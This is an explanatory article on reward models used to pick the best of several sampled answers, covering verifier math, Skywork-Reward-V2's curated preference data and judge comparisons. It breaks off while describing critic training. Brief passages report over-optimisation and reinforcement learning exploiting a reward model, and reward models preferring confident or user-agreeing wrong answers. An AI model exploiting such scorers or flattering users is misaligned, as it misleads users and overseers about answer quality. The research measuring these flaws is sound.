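# Reward models as selectors at inference time: how they are trained, combined and compared with prompted judges

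## Background: picking one answer from many with a learned scorer

A large language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. The same prompt therefore tends to yield a different response on each run, and on a hard problem some responses will be right and others wrong. Best-of-N sampling uses this variation by sampling N responses, scoring them with a second model or a fixed rule, and giving the user only the one with the highest score. Each sampled response is called a candidate, and whatever picks among them is called a selector.

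A reward model is a model trained to give such scores. Developers also use reward models during training, to push a language model towards responses that score well. At inference time, when the trained language model is answering prompts, the reward model only chooses among its responses. Developers usually also want to use a reward model on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on, so much of its value depends on whether it works on those too.

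### Best-of-N, step by step

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, give the standard definition, which has three steps:

1. Sample N candidates y₁, …, y_N independently from the language model (the generator) for one prompt x.
2. Score each candidate with a reward model r, which gives N numbers r(x, y₁), …, r(x, y_N).
3. Return the candidate with the largest number and discard the rest.

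The procedure compares scores only between responses to the same prompt. This matters because many reward models learn from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one. Jacobson and colleagues point out that such training (usually with the Bradley-Terry loss) determines only the relative order of responses to a prompt. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not mean the first response is better, and a developer who wants to discard every response below a fixed score has to rescale the scores first.

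Picking one answer from N candidates requires generating and scoring all N for every prompt, with diminishing returns as N grows. The candidates can be generated in parallel, but the batch finishes only when its longest response does.

### What can do the selecting

The strictest selector is a proof checker, a program such as Lean that accepts a formal mathematical proof only if it is correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call this an oracle verifier in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. A verifier is a selector whose score is meant to measure whether a response is correct, not whether people like it. A proof checker works only when both the problem and the answer are written in its formal language, so it can't be used for most of what people ask language models.

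Unit tests do a similar job for code. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output, so they need code that runs and somebody to write the tests. They also cover only the inputs the test writer thought of. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, and ran them against much larger hidden test suites. Some failed, and the share that failed was larger for weaker models.

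Majority voting needs no scorer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many chains of reasoning and returned the most frequent final answer. With 40 samples from Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting works only where answers can match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters do, and only where the right answer is the most common. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that as samples increase, the accuracy of voting converges to a limit that depends only on the generator's distribution of answers. Weighting each vote by a reward model's score raises that limit, provided the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average.

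How much a trained selector improves on voting varies by task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares the two on prompts where the 32 candidates included both right and wrong answers. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the trained selector had an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for voting. On grade-school maths, the selector was right on 76.5% of prompts and voting on about 75.4%. When most candidates were correct, voting was already near-perfect and the trained selector did not improve on it.

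The trained selectors are reward models, which come in two forms. A scalar reward model reads the prompt and a candidate and outputs a number in one pass. A generative reward model, or critic, writes an evaluation first and then gives a score or verdict. Both need labelled data, either preference pairs or candidates marked correct and incorrect. Reward models also differ in what they score. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each reasoning step and combines the step scores. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines these two distinctions to get four kinds of model.

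A prompted judge doesn't need the labelled data, because it is a general-purpose language model that a developer asks to score or compare the candidates. The model must be able to tell a good response from a bad one, and the developer needs enough compute to run a large model over every candidate. Judges also have known faults. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) lists poor calibration, a bias towards responses in certain positions and a bias towards the judge's own outputs.

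### Two systems from 2021

Two OpenAI papers from late 2021 set the pattern for learned selection, one for correctness and one for human preference.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model for two passes over the training problems, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. The verifier would now be called a scalar outcome reward model, although it made a prediction after every token, which reduced overfitting. At test time they sampled 100 candidate solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest.

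A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters, a gain equivalent to making the model about 30 times larger. With 175 billion parameters in both roles the system solved 55% of problems, against 35% for the fine-tuned model alone, in the figures that Wang and colleagues later collected. (OpenAI announced "nearly twice the accuracy", which is generous if the 35% is right.)

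Some of the paper's smaller findings have held up. Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to the search finding solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly, an early case of over-optimisation. Taking a vote among the top three to five of 100 candidates worked better than choosing the top one. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics to distinguish between solutions from a given generator. If so, there is little reason to expect it to work on another generator's solutions, let alone on another subject. They did not test this, since the training problems, test problems and candidates all came from one source.

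In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied selection to questions with no single right answer. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and write a referenced answer of about a paragraph to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Human labellers compared pairs of answers, and the team trained a scalar reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. The best system sampled 64 answers and returned the one with the highest reward. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most upvoted Reddit answer 69% of the time.

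Nearly all the comparisons (98%) came from that forum. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, the system still did better than plain GPT-3, but it sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources. Nakano and colleagues guessed that the change in question type caused this. The result doesn't isolate the reward model's effect, because the questions also differed from those the generator was trained on.

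Since then, tasks have grown much longer and developers have started to combine selectors. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, without selecting among attempts. According to R&D World, Anthropic reached 82% in its separate "high compute" results by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding those that broke the visible tests, and then using an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. General models have also become strong enough to serve as judges without training for the task, an approach that neither of the two 2021 papers proposed.

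### Pass@K and the generation-verification gap

The highest accuracy a selector can achieve is Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of the K candidates is correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as Pass@K minus the selector's accuracy, so the gap measures how often the generator produced a correct answer but the selector chose a wrong one.

Researchers usually estimate Pass@K from a larger pool to reduce noise. If a problem has n samples of which c are correct, its contribution is

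1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that K samples from the pool are all wrong. Averaging over problems gives Pass@K.

The gap can be very large. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised Pass@K from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best improvement from voting or a reward model was from 40.5% to 41.4%, so almost all of the gain from extra samples was lost at selection.

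*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests selection on questions about long videos. On Video-Holmes, a benchmark of 1,837 questions with six options each, a single response from the generator was right 55.6% of the time. With eight candidates, majority voting reached 58.9%, the best selector (GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted as a judge and given the video again) reached 62.0%, and Pass@8 was 78.8%. The gap of nearly 17 points between the best selector and Pass@8 probably overstates what better selection could gain, because Pass@8 also counts lucky guesses, which a selector has no good grounds for picking. Eight blind guesses at a six-option question would include the right answer 76.7% of the time.

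The same study suggests that a judge can beat majority voting because it is good at solving the questions itself, rather than at choosing among candidates. On another benchmark, TempCompass, a prompted judge called Muse Spark 1.1 beat majority voting by almost eight points, but it scored about one point higher still when asked the questions directly, without the candidates. The gain came from using a better solver, and the candidates contributed nothing. Weak judges do benefit from the candidates. Phi-3.5-V, a small open model, answered 32.5% of Video-Holmes questions correctly by itself and 51.8% when it could choose among candidates, which was still 7 points below majority voting.

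### A worked example

If N is 8 and each candidate independently has a 0.3 probability of being correct, the probability that all eight are wrong is 0.7⁸, or 5.8%, so Pass@8 is 94.2%.

Now add a yes/no verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. The system picks at random among the accepted candidates, or among all of them if the verifier accepts none. A given candidate is

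- correct and accepted with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27,
- wrong and accepted with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

The verifier therefore accepts a candidate with probability 0.41, and 0.27/0.41 = 65.9% of the candidates it accepts are correct. With eight candidates, it accepts at least one 98.5% of the time. Multiplying these two percentages gives 64.9%, and the cases where it accepts none add less than 0.1 points. Final accuracy is about 65%, and the generation-verification gap is about 29 points.

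| N | Pass@N | Accuracy with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 58.5% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 65.8% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 65.9% |

More samples barely help after the eighth. They make it more certain that the verifier will accept something, but they do not change the mix of right and wrong among what it accepts, and that mix sets the limit at 65.9%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula. If a is the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all, accuracy after N samples is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), and the ceiling is a/s. (Iyengar counts it as a failure when the verifier accepts nothing, so the formula gives less than the table for small N: 27.0% for one candidate and 42.9% for two. From eight candidates on, the difference is below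 0.1 points.)

The formula also shows that false positives are the verifier's errors to fix. If the verifier accepted every correct candidate but still accepted 20% of the wrong ones, the ceiling would rise only to 68.2%. If it still rejected 10% of the correct candidates but accepted only 5% of the wrong ones, the ceiling would be 88.5%. More sampling makes up for missed correct answers by producing others, but it doesn't make up for false positives.

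All of this assumes that candidates are independent, that every problem is equally hard, and that the verifier's error rates are the same everywhere. Real problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar gives an example from MATH, where a single attempt by Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

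Verifiers also repeat their mistakes. In Iyengar's data from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight prompted judges. So taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one made almost no difference there. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change added 1.2 to 4.8 points.

A verifier's false-positive rate also changes with the generator. Iyengar finds that the original HumanEval tests pass 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's wrong programs are closer to being right. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding of more false positives from weaker models, because they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A weak model writes so many wrong programs that many pass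 even at a low rate. Stroebl and colleagues also show that when a wrong answer does harm, as buggy code does, the best number of attempts is often below ten even if computing is free. The problems that need many attempts are the hard ones, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

Best-of-N with a reward model picks the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one. Its accuracy is therefore limited by how often candidates at the very top of the score range are correct, which can be higher or lower than the average among accepted candidates. Iyengar tested one scorer, a combination of many judges and reward models, on two benchmarks. On MATH-500, its top-scoring candidate was correct 86 to 93% of the time, well above the roughly 81% from selection by judges. On GPQA, it was correct about 43% of the time, below the 46 to 49% from a single judge call.

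### Selecting with a reward model and training on it

A developer can also use a reward model to train the generator, through reinforcement learning that makes high-scoring responses more likely. This training happens once, and afterwards each prompt needs only one response. Selection requires generating N responses to every prompt, but it leaves the generator unchanged, so the developer can replace or remove the selector without retraining anything.

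Nakano and colleagues tried both selection and reinforcement learning with the same WebGPT reward model. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same generator 68% of the time. They preferred the generator trained by reinforcement learning to the original 58% of the time, and combining the two methods gave little benefit over selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection did better. It used more computing per question, and it let the system visit many more websites and then evaluate what it had found. The reward model had learned mostly from answers generated without reinforcement learning, with or without selection, which may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Reinforcement learning also made the generator's answers less varied, which left less to select from. Cobbe and colleagues had found a similar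 problem with ordinary fine-tuning. After the first few passes through the data, the chance that 100 samples included a correct solution fell sharply, even while single-sample accuracy kept improving.

A selector can return only what the generator has sampled, whereas training the generator can in principle make a rare correct answer common. On the 44 MATH problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solves, even a perfect selector with ten candidates would nearly always have only wrong answers to choose from.

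## Skywork-Reward-V2: a scalar reward model built on curated preferences

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of scalar reward models that Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, released in July 2025. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a standard architecture and training loss, and their contribution is the training data. They selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million public ones, using human annotators, language models and their own earlier reward models to decide which labels to trust.

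### From a language model to a scorer

At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Its last layer, the language-model head, converts the hidden state into a score for every token that could come next. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace this head with one that converts the hidden state into a single number. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this change for a related Skywork model that also takes images as input. The new head is one fully connected layer applied to the hidden state after the last token of the response, when the model has processed the prompt and the whole response. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) adds a head with only 2,048 parameters to a model with 2 billion.

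In the Skywork text models the head starts with random weights, so its scores mean nothing until training. Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted probability that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%.

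The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | 18% | 1.70 | 0.82 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which sets how hard a pair pushes the two scores apart. It is close to zero for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, and largest for pairs that it ranks the wrong way round. This makes wrong labels harmful, because once a model is good, a pair with its label reversed looks like a serious mistake and produces one of the largest corrections, in the wrong direction.

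*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on score differences. If a model adds 10 to the score of every response to one prompt, the differences stay the same, because (r(x, A) + 10) − (r(x, B) + 10) = r(x, A) − r(x, B). The predicted probabilities and losses therefore stay the same too. Training never determines the offset for a prompt, so scores can't be compared across prompts, as Jacobson and colleagues pointed out.

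The formula also assumes that preferences form a single consistent ranking. If A beats B and B beats C, each with 82% probability, then A must beat C with 95% probability. Real labels sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, particularly on subjective questions or when two answers are nearly equal. Liu and colleagues accept the Bradley-Terry model as an approximation and try to remove the contradictions from the data.

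### The first Skywork-Reward

The first version, from October 2024, already tried to get more from less data. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) cut about 378,000 public pairs to about 80,000. Most of the cuts came from Magpie, a group of synthetic datasets that made up 93% of the pool. Language models had written Magpie's prompts and responses, and an older reward model called ArmoRM had picked the better response in each pair. The team kept the 30% of maths and coding pairs with the highest ArmoRM scores and 10% of the rest. Magpie still supplied about 73% of the final dataset, so most of the labels came from another reward model rather than people.

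The team trained two models on these pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The larger model, built on Google's Gemma-2-27B, gave the better response the higher score 93.8% of the time and ranked first. The same base model scored 88.1% after training on an earlier public mixture of 700,000 pairs, and 92.6% after training on all 378,000 pairs before filtering. So the change of source datasets added 4.5 points, and the filtering added another 1.2.

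Liu and colleagues also tried seven other losses. None beat Bradley-Terry, though four came within half a point of it. The worst, at 87.6, was a cross-entropy loss that pushes every chosen response towards a high score and every rejected one towards a low score. It is the only one of the eight not based on the difference between the two scores, so its result suggests that preference pairs are a poor source of absolute scores.

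While the team was writing the paper, the RewardBench maintainers told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark's. These prompts were in a part of Magpie that Llama-3.1-405B had written. The maintainers suspected that the model had been trained on the benchmark prompts and had reproduced them. For version 0.2 of the dataset, the team removed 4,957 pairs (count from *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, 2026) and retrained both models.

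After the overlapping pairs were removed, scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8B model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27B model. The scores should have fallen if the overlap had been inflating them. Liu and colleagues guess that many of the removed pairs had labels that disagreed with RewardBench's. The cleaning left 445 overlapping prompts, but removing those too made virtually no difference.

Liu and colleagues tested 31 open reward models and found that a rise in RewardBench scores from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently come with better scores on newer benchmarks. Of the 20 highest-ranked models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. The team concluded that preference data was holding reward models back.

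### Sorting 40 million pairs

The new pool, SynPref-40M, combines more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote the prompt, the responses or both in over 99% of the pairs. 40% of the pairs are about finding information, 33% about coding and 7.5% about maths. Over 95% are in English. The team sorted the pool in two stages.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. Language models first described each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities a user would want, and how to judge that particular case. Human annotators then labelled some of the pairs. They could use search engines and language models, and had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code, but they made the final decision themselves. These human labels are called gold, and labels from language models are called silver. The team trained the reward model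 on silver pairs and tested it on gold ones.

This stage ran for eight rounds, each with three steps:

1. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver pairs, and keep the version that is most accurate on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, take the probability p that the model gives to the human label, and retrieve the k most similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. If p is 0.5 or less, k is 8. Otherwise k is 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.
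3. Ask several strong language models to label each retrieved pair, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model judges more than once, and the team combines the judgements first within each model and then across models. The results become new silver pairs.

Every gold pair the model gets wrong therefore brings in eight new pairs. A correct prediction with p = 0.6 brings in four, and one with p = 0.82 (a score difference of 1.5) brings in two. As a result, most of the labelling goes to topics where the current reward model does badly.

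The second stage filtered the remaining 39 million pairs without collecting new human labels. It used the best reward model from the first stage and a separate "gold" reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. A pair stayed in the dataset if its original label agreed with the gold reward model and also with either the best reward model or the language-model judges. The language models judged only the pairs on which the best reward model disagreed with the original label. This left 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

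The team then compared a sample of these decisions with human judgement. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the new filter kept, compared with 71% when the two first-generation Skywork models did the filtering.

The human part of the work was small. Fewer than 20 annotators, some of them authors of the paper, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs in total. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

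### What the curation added

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of this process on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs and measured the average score across several benchmarks. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data produced a model no better than the seed model. They also trained a reward model on each of the popular public datasets. The best averaged 69.4, and a model trained on all the public datasets together averaged 68.9.

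Filtering with language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance. The team then compared three ways of using human annotators, starting from a seed model that scored 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus the description of each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

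The three groups of annotations covered different sets of pairs, and Liu and colleagues had already found that the choice of set could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided human labels is within that range, so this experiment does not show that human judgement by itself improves a reward model much. The large gain came when people had a guideline for each pair and could look things up, run code and consult language models.

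A longer experiment does show that people were necessary. Over eight rounds with no human labels, in which only the reward model and language models filtered the pairs, the average rose from 71.0 to 74.2. With human guidance it reached 79.0, and a single guided round had already brought it to 74.0. Liu and colleagues note that they could not afford to run the labelling at scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time, so the result may not hold for better models.

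On objective questions, language models alone agreed with the gold labels 75% of the time, people without language models 81%, and language models with human examples retrieved for each pair 93%. This comparison favours methods that combine people and language models, because the annotators who made the gold labels had also used language models. For objective pairs, a language model had often marked each response correct or incorrect before the annotator read it.

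### Flipping the discarded labels

The 14 million discarded pairs were still useful. If the filter correctly flags a pair as mislabeled, swapping the chosen and rejected responses fixes the label. In the eight-round experiment, adding these flipped pairs raised the final average from 79.0 to 83.0. Liu and colleagues also trained an experimental version of their best 8B model on the 26 million curated pairs plus flipped pairs from the discarded pool. It averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the standard version.

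Flipping works only if the filter is reliable. In the run without human guidance, flipping made almost no difference (74.5 against 74.2). With the full filter, people agreed with 92% of the flips in a sample. If that rate held for all 14 million, nearly a third of the public pairs in the pool would have reversed labels. That seems like a lot, even for synthetic data, and many of the discarded pairs may be close calls. Liu and colleagues call the finding purely empirical and did not check the flipped pairs further.

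### Results on selection

The team built its reward models from seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The best earlier open reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averaged 73.8 on the seven benchmarks, and the new 1.7B model averaged 75.2. The 1.7B model scored lower than the 70B model on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, but higher on the other five. INF-ORM's training data is related to that of the first Skywork-Reward, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, so the comparison is largely between a large model trained on older data and a small one trained on newer data. In a preliminary run, an 8B model passed the earlier record after training on only 290,000 curated pairs.

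The choice of base model also matters a lot. With the same data and nearly the same number of parameters, the version built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8, while the one built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3. This 6.5-point gap is larger than the gap between the 1.7B and 8B Qwen models.

Two of the benchmarks test best-of-N directly. RMB covers 49 kinds of everyday task and scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

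| Selector | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 63.1 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o as a prompted judge | 63.9 | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| V2, Qwen3-1.7B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.1 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3 | 82.8 | 82.5 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B with flipped pairs | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.4 |

PPE Correctness uses problems with known answers from five sources, covering maths, coding, general knowledge, graduate science and following exact instructions, with 32 responses to each problem. Every V2 model became more accurate as it chose among more candidates, except the 1.7B model on the science questions. This is a good sign, but 32 candidates may be too few to reveal over-optimisation, which lowered accuracy in the maths experiments of Cobbe and colleagues only after about 400.

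The results also differ by type of task. Liu and colleagues combined the votes of the language models that had labelled their data into a single prompted judge. It averaged 86.0, about the same as the standard 8B reward model, which is much smaller than those language models and needs far less compute to score many candidates. The reward model did better on RMB, with 86.4 to the judge's 82.6. It did worse on PPE Correctness, which tests telling right answers from wrong ones, with 83.4 to the judge's 89.6. On a set of hard coding comparisons, the reward model scored 78.6 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 100.

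### Style and substance

Reward models often give higher scores to responses that are longer or better formatted. *RM-Bench*, a 2024 paper by Liu, Yao and colleagues (a separate group from the Skywork team), gives an example with three short answers about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but it lowered the score only to 4.47. A wrong answer with an extra clause on the end got 4.66, so best-of-N with these three candidates would return it.

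Their benchmark tests this on 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, maths and code. Each prompt has a good and a bad response, and GPT-4o rewrote both in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. That gives nine comparisons per prompt. The good response has the more elaborate style in the "easy" comparisons, the same style as the bad one in the "normal" comparisons, and the less elaborate style in the "hard" comparisons. A model that judged only by content would score the same on all three.

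The first Skywork 8B model scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, worse than guessing. The fault seems to lie in the data, because *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a different base model, Gemma-2-9B, on version 0.2 of the dataset and got 42.4%. The V2 paper reports much better results:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
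| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| V2, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B with flipped pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

Better data alone did not remove style bias. The 1.7B V2 model still scored 33 points lower on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, close to INF-ORM's drop of 38. Only the larger V2 models were much more resistant, and the Llama-based model was far more resistant than the Qwen-based one.

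### How far to trust the results

Nearly all of these numbers come from the developers. The work appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. Later papers often include the V2 models in their comparisons, but the V2 scores in *Skill-RM* (2026), for example, match the developers' to the decimal place, so they were probably copied rather than measured again.

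At least one of the scores that the V2 paper reports for older models looks wrong. It lists an RM-Bench average of 64.7 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, while *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists 72.1. This is also the only model in the V2 paper's results that does worse on the easy comparisons than on the normal ones, which suggests an error in that test run. The V2 models would still be far ahead if the higher score is correct.

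Overlap with the benchmarks is a more serious worry, since the training data comes from dozens of public datasets that draw on many of the same sources. The team removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. They then searched the prompts and responses for shared runs as short as five and had a language model check the matches, and none was a real overlap. These checks should catch copies, but they would miss a benchmark problem that somebody had reworded or translated.

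Some of the V2 models' success could come from learning the preferences of OpenAI's models, which the benchmarks partly reflect. Annotators used GPT-4o and other language models to help label the training data, while GPT-4 rated the responses in RMB and GPT-4o wrote most of those in RM-Bench. The team also tested against human judgement on a private set of pairs, where the 8B model matched the human labels 81.2% of the time and GPT-4o 74.3%. This is reassuring, although the company behind the V2 models also collected those labels.

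The annotators also prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and they discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which response was better. About three quarters of the data is objective. This selection probably made the labels cleaner, but it left fewer examples of good responses that differ only slightly, and best-of-N often involves choosing between such responses.

The most thorough independent test is *One Bias After Another*, in which Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, three of them from the V2 family. They found several biases that the developers' benchmarks had not revealed.

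Fein and colleagues tested for length bias by pairing a wrong answer to a grade-school maths problem with either a short correct answer or a padded version of it more than twice as long. Older reward models tend to favour long answers. Several newer ones, including the V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B, had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. On RM-Bench the same model chose the longer correct response 97% of the time, so it seems to penalise padding and not useful detail. This is a minor fault in a selector. Removing the direction in the hidden state that corresponds to length raised best-of-64 accuracy on held-out maths problems from 62.1% to only 62.8%, averaged over the five models.

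Two other biases look more harmful. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average, and all five models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. The models also tended to favour answers that agreed with the user. When Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could answer correctly, the V2 models favoured that suggestion 24% of the time (Qwen3-8B), 31% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 43% (Qwen3-0.6B). A selector with this bias can pick a candidate that agrees with a mistaken user over a correct one. Removing a direction from the hidden state did not fix this bias, because the models also use agreement with the user as a sign of real quality.

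Other outside tests give mixed results on how well the V2 approach carries over to new tasks. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compared a Skywork model with judges that score responses against a written list of criteria. Skywork had the best average across three benchmarks, 90.3, and did especially well on safety. But it scored only 64.1 on judging whether responses follow exact instructions, while the best criteria-based judge scored 81.9. *CodeScaler* (2026) used a general Skywork model as the reward for training code generators, and it did worse than running tests. CodeScaler's own reward model, trained on verified coding problems, did better than the tests. This experiment involved training rather than selection, but it suggests that 26 million general pairs, a third of them about coding, can't replace data from programs that have been run.

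### Scalar reward models in 2026

The V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B was still the strongest scalar model in *Skill-RM*'s June 2026 comparison. Skywork did not train anything larger than 8B because of the cost, and it is unclear how much a larger model would gain. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models led at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved only marginally up to 70 billion, while reward models that write out an evaluation improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. The scalar models it tested included the first-generation Skywork model, so the finding may partly reflect older data.

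Some newer work changes the scoring head instead of the data. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue that a single score hides disagreement. In one widely used preference dataset, annotators agreed only about 63% of the time. A response that half of readers love and half dislike can get the same middling score as one that everyone finds acceptable.

The model keeps a language model fixed and replaces the usual head with a small diffusion network, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a reward. Running the head several times on the same response gives different rewards, and their spread is an estimate of how much people would disagree. The model matched or beat a standard scalar head with the same base model and training data, and its rewards split into more distinct groups on responses where human annotators disagreed more.

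For best-of-N, a developer can average the sampled rewards for each response and choose the response with the highest average, as with any scalar model. A more cautious option is to rank responses by the low end of their sampled rewards, which penalises responses that some people would strongly dislike. Only the small head runs again for each sample, so the language model processes each response only once.

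## DeepSeek-GRM and other reward models that write a critique before scoring

Scalar reward models such as Skywork-Reward-V2 output a score without first writing out any reasoning. A generative reward model, or critic, writes an evaluation before scoring, in which it can redo a calculation or go through a list of criteria. Its sampled evaluations also vary, so a developer can collect several for the same candidate and combine their scores, whereas an ordinary scalar model would give the same score each time.

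*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a math problem where a critic that wrote out its working caught an error that a scalar verifier missed. In the problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for taking both. The pair therefore costs $16, but the candidate solution overlooks the word "each" and uses $8. The scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, where 1 means certainly correct. The critic calculated the $16, compared it with the solution's figure, and gave a score of 0.0015.

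### Training on evaluations with the right verdict

Zhang and colleagues trained their maths critics by imitation, on evaluations that another language model had written:

1. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro solved grade-school problems from GSM8K, and the final answers showed which solutions were correct.
2. The same model then evaluated each solution step by step and ended with "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether the answer was correct. Its prompt included a reference solution that reached the right answer.
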